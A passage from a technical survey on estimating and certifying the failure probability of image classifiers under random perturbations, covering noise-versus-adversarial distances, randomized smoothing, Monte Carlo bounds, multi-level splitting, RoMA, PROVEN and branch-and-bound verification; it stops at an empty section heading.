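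They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as the noise errors would suggest. This is a good rule of thumb, but it can mislead for a single image. Noise with σ = 0.08 changed the label of a panda photograph to "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be about 0.25 away, and they found one at 0.19. But an attack that could aim at any class found an error at 0.024, labeled "indri", a kind of lemur.

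A network trained adversarially on MNIST digits does not follow the rule. It withstands small perturbations well, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learned to threshold each pixel, which removes small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels and makes the network's response far from linear.

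Even so, noise is a useful check on claimed defences. Several published ImageNet defences had made the attacker's search fail without removing the adversarial examples. None of the ones Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns any error region that receives a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies of x. For each noisy copy, measure the distance to the nearest error. Then

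median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when the error region is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

The theorem bounds distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image x, which is easy to miss because the right-hand side is the same expression as before. In high dimensions, the noisy copies lie far from x.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and the classifier is right everywhere within a Euclidean distance of 5.71 from x and wrong everywhere beyond. Noisy copies lie about 5.54 from x, and 1% of them land beyond 5.71, so the error rate is 1%. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance given by the flat-boundary formula.

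Ford and colleagues write that a non-zero error rate in noise "logically implies" small adversarial perturbations, and they state that this applies to perturbations of noisy images. Adversarial examples near the clean image are a separate, empirical finding, which depends on the boundaries being nearly flat.

They also measured distances from noisy images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found all five of their networks already close to the theoretical limit. A network near this limit can move its errors farther from noisy images only by making fewer of them, and the required error rate falls quickly with distance. At σ = 0.6, a flat boundary 5 units away corresponds to an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

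### What a failure probability implies about the worst case

When r covers every part of the ball, p(x) = 0 rules out adversarial examples (ties aside) only because a network's scores are continuous. Robey and colleagues note that at tolerance ρ = 0 their criterion becomes the essential supremum, the highest loss left after discarding any set of perturbations that has probability zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this limit. Without continuity, the guarantee is weaker, because a program that checks a list of exceptions before classifying could fail on one exact perturbation without changing the essential supremum.

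If r only produces perturbations within the radius, a positive p(x) proves that an adversarial example exists there, because each failing perturbation gives one. An upper limit on p(x) that is above zero, however small, is compatible with an adversarial example at any distance from x.

To see how extreme this can be, imagine a classifier that labels a photograph correctly unless all 3,072 numbers rise, by however little. Under uniform noise, each number rises with probability one half, so

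p(x) = 2⁻³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁹²⁵.

No practical amount of random testing would find a failure, but a slightly brighter copy of the photograph fails, and the change can be arbitrarily small. The failing region is half as wide as the permitted box in every dimension, yet it has almost no probability because there are so many dimensions. An attacker who plants a failure can choose a region like this.

### Turning a probability into a worst-case radius

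Randomized smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee out of a failure probability by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier F and define a new classifier G by majority vote: G(x) is the label that F returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. Let p_A be the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. They prove that G returns the same label for every perturbation δ whose Euclidean length is below

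R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If we know only that the runner-up's p_B is at most 1 − p_A, this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). When σ = 0.25 and the winning label gets 99% of the votes, R is 0.58.

For a given perturbation δ, the proof considers all base classifiers that return label A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and finds the one that returns A least often when the noise is centred on x + δ. This worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It still returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other base classifier with the same p_A returns A at least as often, so the vote cannot flip inside that radius.

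No larger radius can be guaranteed, because a linear classifier's vote can flip under any longer perturbation. With μ = 1 − p_A, the formula for R is the same as the flat-boundary distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which was only an estimate for F but is a guaranteed radius for G.

The guarantee does not apply to F. For example, the classifier that fails when every number rises has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to the photograph, but its majority vote doesn't flip under uniform brightening until every number has risen by about 3.5σ. Smoothing doesn't help a linear classifier, because G and F are then identical. For the image with a margin of 0.1, the formula returns a Euclidean radius of 0.1, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The corner of the box that random testing samples from is 1.74 away, so certifying the whole box would take a much larger margin.

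For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and calculated a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the radius is too large, not a share of perturbations that may fail. On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of the 500 test images, and was 67% accurate on unperturbed images. At radius 3, their best result was 12%. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 12.

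Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, p_A might be slightly below 1, so the largest certifiable radius at that confidence is about 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

### Where smoothing stands

Cohen and colleagues had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs often misclassifies very noisy ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the newer approach, which first cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then passes it to an ordinary pre-trained classifier. The certificate then covers the majority vote of the combined model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this combination with state-of-the-art results.

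The main obstacle is still computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. The paper's method trains a second network to predict the vote shares instead of sampling them for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network, but the justification for the radius then depends partly on that approximation.

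*LipNeXt* (2026) raises a second objection, that a certificate that may be false 0.1% of the time is unsuitable for security-critical uses and that lowering this rate takes many more samples. The point about security is fair wherever a guarantee must be absolute. The point about samples is overstated, at least for images on which the votes are unanimous, because cutting the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius.

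A third limit is that G must be used in place of F. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) points out that smoothing doesn't help when the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations. The deployed system also has to take a vote over noisy copies of the input for every prediction. This takes far less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image. But the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, and an attacker can push an image towards such a tie.

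The average certified radius over a test set, which researchers often report, can also misrepresent progress in smoothing. Since R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, easy images dominate the average. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. They also found that training methods that improved the average made networks consistently less robust on hard images. They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A across images instead. When the true label is the reference, 1 − p_A is the failure probability p(x) of the base classifier under Gaussian noise, so this distribution gives the quantile accuracy at every tolerance.

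## Estimating the failure probability around one input by sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates the failure probability p(x) directly. It draws n perturbations from r, runs the network on each perturbed copy of x, and counts the copies that change the label. If k copies fail, the estimate is k/n. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works even when the weights are secret. For a given p(x), the estimate's accuracy depends only on n, regardless of the size of the network or the image.

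Rare failures are hard to detect by sampling. The linear classifier with a margin of 0.1 fails on about one perturbation in 60 million, so a tester who samples 20,000 perturbations will almost certainly see no failures.

### Sample sizes for plain Monte Carlo

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the estimate lands far from the truth. For any t above zero,

Pr[ |k/n − p(x)| > t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

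Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for n gives n = ln(2/α)/(2t²). Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (t = 0.01, α = 0.05) requires 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400, runs of the network. Reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many runs.

The inequality holds for every possible value of p(x), so its bound is looser than necessary when p(x) is near zero. Suppose all 18,400 copies keep their label. The one-sided version of the inequality then gives p(x) ≤ 0.009. But if p(x) were 0.009, the probability that all 18,400 copies would keep their label would be about 10⁻⁷², so the sample supports a much lower limit.

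To find that limit, note that n clean runs in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). Any p above ln(1/α)/n would make the clean record less likely than α. After n clean runs, therefore,

p(x) ≤ ln(1/α)/n at confidence level 1 − α.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n. The 18,400 runs without a failure give p(x) ≤ 0.00016, about 55 times lower than the earlier limit.

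By the same rule, showing that p(x) ≤ 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence takes 3 billion runs without a failure. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million runs of an image network with 2 million parameters. At that speed, 3 billion runs would take 25 days for a single photograph.

When some copies do fail, the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, takes over. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have probability exactly α:

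Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With k = 0 the equation reduces to the 3/n rule. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and ten failures raise it to about 17/n. So 10 failures in 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.001 and an exact upper limit of 0.0017, where Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.013. (The lower limit on p_A that Cohen and colleagues calculated is the mirror image of this bound.)

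If a tester computes a 95% limit for each of 1,000 photographs, around 50 of the limits may be false. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 are true, the tester can use α = 0.00005 for each one. The limit after n runs with no failures then becomes 9.9/n instead of 3/n, so reaching the same limit takes about three times as many runs.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

All these bounds require the tester to fix n before sampling. A tester who only wants to know whether p(x) is below a tolerance ρ would rather stop once the answer is clear, but stopping in response to the results can invalidate the bound. Suppose p(x) is slightly above 0.01. A batch of 300 samples will have no failures about 5% of the time, and the 3/n rule would then wrongly give p(x) ≤ 0.01. If the tester discards each batch that contains a failure and starts again, the chance of reaching this false conclusion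 within 14 batches is about one half.

Recomputing Hoeffding's limits after every run has the same flaw. With probability 1, the limits will exclude the true value at some point if the tester continues long enough.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a wider error margin that stays valid however the tester decides to stop. With confidence 1 − α, the estimate after n runs is within

√( [0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8] / n )

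of the truth. Their algorithm certifies the input once the estimated failure rate plus this margin is at most ρ, and rejects it once the estimate minus the margin exceeds ρ. Otherwise it draws another sample. The flexibility has a price: a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 63,000 runs, compared with 18,400 for a fixed n.

Zhang and colleagues perturbed images by rotating, shifting, rescaling, recolouring or blurring them, so r is a distribution over quantities such as angle and distance. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an ordinarily trained network was 76.8% accurate under random rotations of up to 35 degrees. The algorithm certified only 32.0% of the images as failing on at most 5% of rotations, with 99.99% confidence for each image. Cutting the allowed error α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³⁰ lowered that share only to 30.3%, because the margin depends on α through a logarithm.

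The true share is probably somewhat higher than 32%, because the algorithm counts a copy as stable only if every class probability moves by less than half the gap between the top two classes. This condition guarantees that the label stays the same, but many copies that fail it also keep their label.

The adaptive margin is also loose when failures are rare. At α = 10⁻¹⁰ and a 5% tolerance, an image needs about 6,900 runs to pass even if no copy fails. Fixing the number of runs at 461 in advance and certifying the image only if no copy fails gives the same assurance, but a single failure then prevents certification.

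Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of model runs by trying easier tests first. The user chooses ρ and a slack γ. Their tool returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − α if p(x) ≤ ρ, and "No" with at least that probability if p(x) > ρ + γ. If p(x) falls between these values, it may return either.

The tool starts with wide intervals on both sides of the tolerance, because it takes few samples to distinguish between failure probabilities at opposite ends of a wide interval. If no test is conclusive, the tool halves the intervals and tests again, until only the interval from ρ to ρ + γ is left. It divides α among all the tests it might run, so the overall chance of a mistake is at most α.

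For ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.001 and 99% confidence, Baluta and colleagues calculate that a fixed-size test would take over 55 million runs, or 1,083 GPU-hours on a 152-layer network. Their tool needs 4,246 runs if the true failure probability is 0.3. Across 38 networks, some with tens of millions of units, it used 27 to 687 times fewer runs than the fixed-size test.

Part of that saving comes from a weak baseline, a fixed-size formula of 12·ln(1/α)/γ² runs, which is six times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires. The 687-fold saving was at ρ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.001, where the tool averaged 80,424 runs. By an exact binomial calculation, a fixed plan of 10,550 runs that tolerates up to four failures meets both of the tool's guarantees. At those settings, a "Yes" rules out only failure probabilities above 0.0011, eleven times the tolerance ρ.

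Baluta and colleagues also looked for the largest radius at which the tool still found failures to be rare, and compared it with the smallest perturbation that projected gradient descent needed to cause a failure. Within each network, images that withstood larger random perturbations usually withstood larger adversarial ones, with an average correlation of 0.86 across the networks. A nearly flat decision boundary would produce this pattern. Baluta and colleagues propose using the random-failure radius to compare networks, but a correlation among the images of one network is weak support for that, because the ratio between the two distances can differ from network to network.

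With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, even a test that allows early stopping needs about 3 billion runs without a failure before it can return "Yes" at 95% confidence. This holds for any valid test of this kind.

### Multi-level splitting

Plain Monte Carlo records only whether each copy fails. Webb and colleagues also use how close it came. Let z_i be the network's score for class i on the perturbed copy, and c the class it assigned to x. The margin score is

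s(δ) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of z_i(x + δ) − z_c(x + δ).

A negative score means the label holds, and a score of zero or more counts as a failure. A copy with a score of −0.1 is closer to failing than one with a score of −5.

Their algorithm, adaptive multi-level splitting, uses these scores to break one rare event into a chain of common ones. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

p(x) = Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last threshold before 0].

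The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on particle transmission. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), it is also called subset simulation. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw N perturbations from r and compute their margin scores.
2. Set L₁ so that the highest-scoring tenth of the perturbations reach it, and record the fraction kept, 0.1.
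3. Discard the rest, and refill the sample to N by copying survivors at random.
4. Move every copy by M steps of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step proposes a small random change. If r is uniform, the copy accepts the change when the new perturbation is still within the radius and still scores at least L₁. Otherwise it stays where it is.
5. Set the next threshold from the moved copies in the same way, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the recorded fractions.

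Step 4 is the most important step because, without it, the sample would consist of duplicates of a few draws. After enough moves, the copies spread out over the whole region above the threshold, in proportion to r.

The linear classifier from earlier has a margin of 0.109, or six standard deviations of a random shift, so its failure probability is 10⁻⁹. The first threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average score, because a tenth of normal draws exceed that value. The next seven are at 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20 and 5.61, and the ninth reaches the boundary at 6.00. Multiplying the nine factors of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹.

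With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the eight rounds of moves between the nine levels take 80 million network runs. If the moves worked perfectly, the estimate would have a relative standard deviation of about 9%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 120 billion runs for the same precision, or 1,500 times as many.

If p(x) is zero, the threshold never reaches zero and the algorithm never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen floor, and return an estimate of zero. In one experiment the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

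### How well splitting worked

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification showed that 172 of the 500 properties specified for this network could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain Monte Carlo, with 10 billion samples per property, found no violation for eight of the 172. It also took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds.

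They then tested image networks, using one with two hidden layers of 256 units for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and one with 2 million parameters for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The splitting estimates matched plain Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough for it to measure. On the largest network, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain Monte Carlo. CIFAR-10 needed more moves per level than MNIST for the same accuracy, as expected, since its inputs contain about four times as many numbers.

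For the rarest events, no independent estimate was available for comparison. The evidence for the accuracy of these estimates is that they stabilized as M grew and that 30 repeated runs agreed closely.

One comparison of splitting with worst-case verification used a network trained on MNIST with a certified training method. The verifier gives a lower bound on the share of images with no adversarial example. Splitting gives an upper bound, the share of images whose estimated failure probability is below the floor. At radii 0.2 and 0.3, the verifier ran out of GPU memory even on this small network, so only splitting produced a figure.

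An upper limit of this kind may be far too high. In the linear example, a floor of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ corresponds to a margin of about 0.4, but adversarial examples exist for margins up to 1.74. Splitting would return zero for every image with a margin between these two values. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such adversarial examples.

### What can go wrong with splitting

The algorithm can make a worse error when failures are not especially rare. Suppose a network has two failing regions. One has probability 10⁻⁹, and the margin score rises gradually toward it across a wide area. The other has probability 10⁻⁷ but is isolated, surrounded by perturbations with below-average scores. With ten thousand initial draws, the algorithm samples the isolated region in about one run in a thousand. In the other runs, the first threshold excludes the perturbations around that region, and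 small moves can't cross the gap. The copies all move toward the first region, and the algorithm returns 10⁻⁹, a hundred times too low.

Repeating the run 30 times would almost certainly give the same wrong answer 30 times, so close agreement between runs is no evidence against this error. In the rare run that hits the pocket, the estimate is near 10⁻⁴, a thousand times too high. The average over very many runs is about right, but that doesn't help someone who runs the algorithm once.

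Poor mixing causes errors even when there are no isolated pockets. If M is too small, the copies stay near the few survivors they came from, so the next fraction is estimated from those neighbourhoods instead of the whole region above the threshold. Webb and colleagues found that keeping a quarter or half of the sample at each level gave estimates that were more biased and more sensitive to M than keeping a tenth.

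In theory, splitting is unbiased if the moves sample each region perfectly and the margin score has a continuous distribution. Real runs use finitely many moves, and the method provides no confidence level for them. A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because the algorithm ends with failing perturbations that anyone can check, but an estimate of zero does not prove that failures are absent or even rare.

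### Discarding one sample at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adds a confidence level to the splitting estimate and reduces the computation it needs. At each step, its "last particle" algorithm discards only the perturbation with the lowest score and replaces it with a copy of one of the others, moved t times. Each step multiplies the running probability by about 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of perturbations.

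If every replacement were an exact, independent draw from the region above the current threshold, the number of steps completed before the threshold first exceeds zero would follow a Poisson distribution with mean −N·ln p(x), so a smaller failure probability p(x) would mean more steps on average. The tester can therefore choose a critical probability p_c and compute a number of steps m such that, if p(x) ≥ p_c, the probability of completing m steps before the threshold exceeds zero is at most α. If the algorithm completes m steps and the threshold has not exceeded zero, it certifies that p(x) is below p_c.

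With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and 99% confidence, m is 64 steps. Tit and colleagues typically use about 50 moves per step, so the test takes roughly 3,200 network runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim.

They estimate a saving of four orders of magnitude over Webb and colleagues' method, based on typical settings of N = 1,000 and 1,000 moves, but this counts only the runs in one iteration. With those settings, splitting needs about ten levels, or 10 million runs, to reach a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so the saving on the whole task is closer to 3,000-fold.

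With N = 2, the algorithm gives a usable yes-or-no answer but a very poor estimate of p(x). The answer is also conservative. A network with p(x) = 10⁻¹², a hundred times lower than required, would pass only about one time in seven, while one with p(x) = 10⁻¹⁸ would pass more than 98% of the time. A larger N makes the test more discriminating but increases the computation in proportion. In an idealized test with Gaussian noise and a linear score, where the computer can draw perfect replacements directly, N = 2 took 167 runs and N = 20 took 1,470.

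The confidence level holds only if the replacements are close to perfect draws, and Tit and colleagues prove that they approach perfect draws as t goes to infinity. With N = 2, both perturbations descend from a single initial draw after the first step, so the confidence level depends on 50 small moves being enough to make each replacement nearly independent of that draw. An isolated region of failures would be very easy to miss, and the stated 99% would not account for that risk.

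To simplify the moves, the algorithm works with a list G of independent standard normal numbers and converts it into a perturbation. For uniform noise, the conversion is δ = ε(2Φ(G) − 1), applied to each number separately. A move mixes G with fresh normal noise G′ as (G + s·G′)/√(1 + s²), where s now denotes the size of the move. The move leaves the normal distribution unchanged, so the algorithm only has to check the margin score.

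### Using the gradient

The methods described so far treat the network as a black box and propose moves in random directions. In thousands of dimensions, most random directions barely change the margin score. One backward pass through the network, however, gives the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the gradient to guide the moves.

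A hard threshold provides no useful gradient, because a perturbation is either above it or below it. The algorithm therefore replaces the thresholds with smooth weights. If V is how far a perturbation's score falls short of zero, the perturbation gets weight exp(−βV). At β = 0 all perturbations count equally, and as β grows the weight concentrates on those that fail. The algorithm raises β in stages, averages the factor by which the weights change at each stage, and multiplies these averages together, much as splitting multiplies fractions. It moves the perturbations by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each one as a ball rolling on a landscape, with the gradient as the force that pulls it towards failures.

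On a linear classifier with a known failure probability, the researchers compared each method's average error over 200 trials, counting a gradient as two network runs. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, using gradients reduced the error when the budget was small, but the advantage vanished as the budget grew. At 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly more accurate at larger budgets as well. The results are error curves, so they don't give a single savings factor. The researchers ran the earlier splitting method with only 20 moves per level, whereas Webb and colleagues had used at least 100.

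A linear classifier is also the easiest case for a gradient, because the same direction leads to failure from every point. Testing on one therefore can't show whether steered copies miss isolated pockets of failure. The new estimator is unbiased, but Tit and colleagues warn that estimates of rare-event probabilities tend to be too low in most runs and far too high in a few, as in the pocket example.

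### Extrapolating from a bell curve

Levy and Katz (2021) wrote *RoMA* with the certification of aircraft parts in mind, where regulators reason about failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. RoMA avoids searching for failures by recording the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class on each perturbed copy. It counts a copy as a failure only if that confidence exceeds a threshold, 60% in their tests, because a system could flag less confident answers for a human. The resulting failure rate is therefore at most p(x), and sometimes well below it.

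If the recorded values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine the share above 0.6. In one example, the values for 10,000 perturbed copies of an image had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of perturbations should exceed it.

The values usually aren't normally distributed. On a CIFAR-10 network, they passed a normality test for fewer than 13% of the test images. For the rest, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value v by (v^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln v when λ = 0, with λ chosen to make the result as close to normal as possible. It transforms the threshold in the same way. If the transformed values still fail the test, RoMA returns no answer, which happened on 10% of queries at radius 0.04. Published averages leave out these queries, which could distort the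 averages if the images are unusually fragile or robust.

The method needs few model runs because every copy helps to fit the curve, whether or not it fails. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation to within a few percent, and the formula for the normal distribution then gives the failure probability. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. Even if normality holds exactly, that estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, because a 4% or 5% error in the standard deviation changes a tail probability that small by about that factor.

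The larger risk is that the distribution isn't normal in the tail. The Anderson–Darling test, which Levy and Katz use to check normality, can't rule this out because it only examines the sampled values, and a thousand normal draws rarely go beyond three or four standard deviations. Levy and Katz are therefore wrong to write that the test guarantees the soundness of the result. Suppose 99.99% of perturbations give values from a normal distribution with the threshold six standard deviations above its mean, while the other 0.01% trigger a confident error. A sample of 1,000 contains none of these errors about 90% of the time. RoMA then estimates a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ when the true one is about 10⁻⁴.

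Existing checks of RoMA don't test this part of the curve. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared RoMA with an exact counting method and found agreement to within 1% on the networks where the exact method finished in 24 hours. An error of 1% is acceptable for a failure rate of 4%, but it is too large to distinguish 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻⁹. At 4%, counting failures among the samples works just as well, because the 10,000 copies in the example should contain about 400 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Levy and colleagues later built gRoMA, the per-class measure, on the same estimates.

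### Assumptions, costs and guarantees

The costs below are for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and, where a confidence level applies, 95% confidence, unless the table states otherwise.

| Method | What it assumes | Network runs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, n fixed in advance | Independent draws from r | 3 billion, all clean | An upper limit on p(x), true with probability at least 1 − α |
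| Sequential tests | Independent draws from r | At least 3 billion to accept; far fewer to reject a network that fails often | A correct decision with probability at least 1 − α, outside any slack |
| Multi-level splitting | Moves that reach every failing region and mix well | About 80 million with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 | No confidence level; every failure it finds is real |
| Last-particle test | The same, with as few as two samples | About 2,700 with N = 2 and 50 moves per step | A false-certificate rate of at most α, if the moves mix perfectly |
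| Gradient-informed sampling | Good mixing and access to gradients | Tens to hundreds of thousands, in tests on a linear classifier at 10⁻¹² | An unbiased estimate, with no confidence level |
| RoMA | Wrong-class confidences that are normal far into the tail, after transformation | About 1,000 | None if the tail is not normal |

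## Computing bounds on the failure probability from the network's weights

Sampling leaves a chance α that the stated limit on the failure probability p(x) is false, and showing that p(x) is below 10⁻⁹ takes billions of runs without a failure. A program with access to the network's weights can avoid both problems. It proves facts about whole regions of perturbations, then calculates how much probability those regions contain. The resulting bounds on p(x) are certain, barring bugs and rounding errors.

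### PROVEN: trapping the network between two linear functions

The failure probability of a linear classifier is easy to bound because the classifier's score is a sum of independent random terms. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) handles neural networks, whose scores don't have this form, by bounding the score above and below with two functions that do.

Let m(δ) be the lead of the original class over one rival class after the perturbation δ, so the rival wins when m(δ) is negative. Worst-case verifiers such as CROWN, the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, already compute linear functions L and U with

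L(δ) ≤ m(δ) ≤ U(δ) for every δ within the radius ε.

They draw straight lines above and below the output of each ReLU whose input can change sign, then combine these lines layer by layer. If m(δ) is negative, so is L(δ), so the rival wins at most as often as L(δ) is negative. (U gives a lower limit on the failure probability in the same way.)

Write L(δ) = b + a₁δ₁ + … + a_dδ_d, where b is its value at the unperturbed image. If the δᵢ are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives, for positive b,

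Pr[L(δ) ≤ 0] ≤ exp( −b² / (2ε²·(a₁² + … + a_d²)) ).

In a small example, an input has 100 numbers, each of which can change by up to ε = 0.1. The network has one hidden unit, which receives the sum z of the 100 changes, and the lead is m = 7 − max(0, z). Since z lies between −10 and 10, the unit's output is at most 5 + z/2, so the lead is at least L = 2 − z/2.

If every number rises by 0.1, then z = 10 and the lead is −3, so an adversarial example exists. A worst-case verifier can certify only radii below 0.07. For random noise, b is 2 and the squared coefficients add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the failure probability is at most exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

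Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 gives a certified radius of 0.098, which is 40% above the worst-case radius. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ gives a radius of 0.085 and takes no more computation.

Using the straight line makes the limit much looser, though. The rival wins only when z exceeds 7, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to z gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten million times lower. The limit from the line also gets looser as the radius grows. Here b = 7 − 50ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.14, and beyond that radius the method certifies nothing, however rare the failures are.

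### What PROVEN gained

Weng and colleagues tested a network for MNIST digits with 3 layers of 1,024 units. They repeatedly drew 10 random images and averaged the largest radius they could certify. When the label had to hold against the rival for every perturbation, the average was 0.0256. Requiring this for only 99.99% of perturbations, which they call a 99.99% confidence level, raised the average by about 45%, to 0.0370.

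Relaxing the requirement further barely increased the radius. On one set of ten images, requiring only 5% of perturbations, rather than 99.99%, to leave the prediction unchanged raised the average radius from 0.0352 to 0.0360. This would be expected if b were already nearly zero, because the linear functions would then limit the radius and the tolerance would hardly matter.

Each bound also covers only one rival class. In a ten-class network, the probability that any of the nine rivals outscores the originally predicted class is at most the sum of their bounds, so nine bounds of 0.0001 give an overall bound of 0.0009.

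The independence assumption matters more. If the noise in the small example is a brightness change that moves all 100 numbers by the same random amount, z is uniform between −10 and 10. It then exceeds 7 in 15% of cases, although the formula gives 0.03%. Blur, fog and shadows also change neighbouring pixels together.

PROVEN's version for Gaussian noise allows correlations, but its guarantee is weaker than it looks because L and U are valid only within the radius and Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Weng and colleagues therefore keep the standard deviation to at most a third of the radius, which puts each number within the radius 99.7% of the time. But an MNIST image has 784 numbers, and if the noise is independent, all of them stay within the radius only about 12% of the time. A valid bound would have to add the probability of leaving the radius.

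### Branch and bound

A linear function fits a small region better than a large one, so a program can tighten the bounds by cutting the region into pieces. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability and narrow the gap until they can tell whether the probability is low enough.

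1. Start with one box that contains every possible input, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.
2. Pick the undecided boxes with the most probability.
3. Bound the network's output on each of them with CROWN.
4. If the bounds prove that a whole box fails, add its probability to the lower limit. If they prove that a whole box is safe, subtract its probability from the upper limit.
5. Cut each remaining box in two along one input. A cheap estimate of the bounds after each possible cut decides which input to use.
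6. Stop if the limits answer the question. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose two inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the network fails when their sum exceeds 1.5, which has probability 0.125. The algorithm cuts the square of possible inputs into quarters and can prove three of them safe, so the upper limit on the failure probability falls to 0.25. Cutting the last quarter into four gives one safe square, one failing square and two undecided ones, each with probability 0.0625. This puts the failure probability between 0.0625 and 0.1875, so the algorithm can stop if the tolerance is 0.2.

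The box can surround one image or cover the whole input space, so the method works with either r or D. The probability of a box must be easy to compute, as it is for independent inputs and many dependent ones, such as those described by a Bayesian network, which builds a joint distribution from simpler conditional ones. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent noise into correlated noise.

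They prove that the bounds are always valid and that the algorithm eventually reaches an answer, unless the probability exactly equals the tolerance or the boundary has positive probability. The proof of termination doesn't cover the cutting rule they used in their experiments, but it does cover a slight variant that performed about as well. The implementation ignores rounding errors.

### Benchmarks and run times

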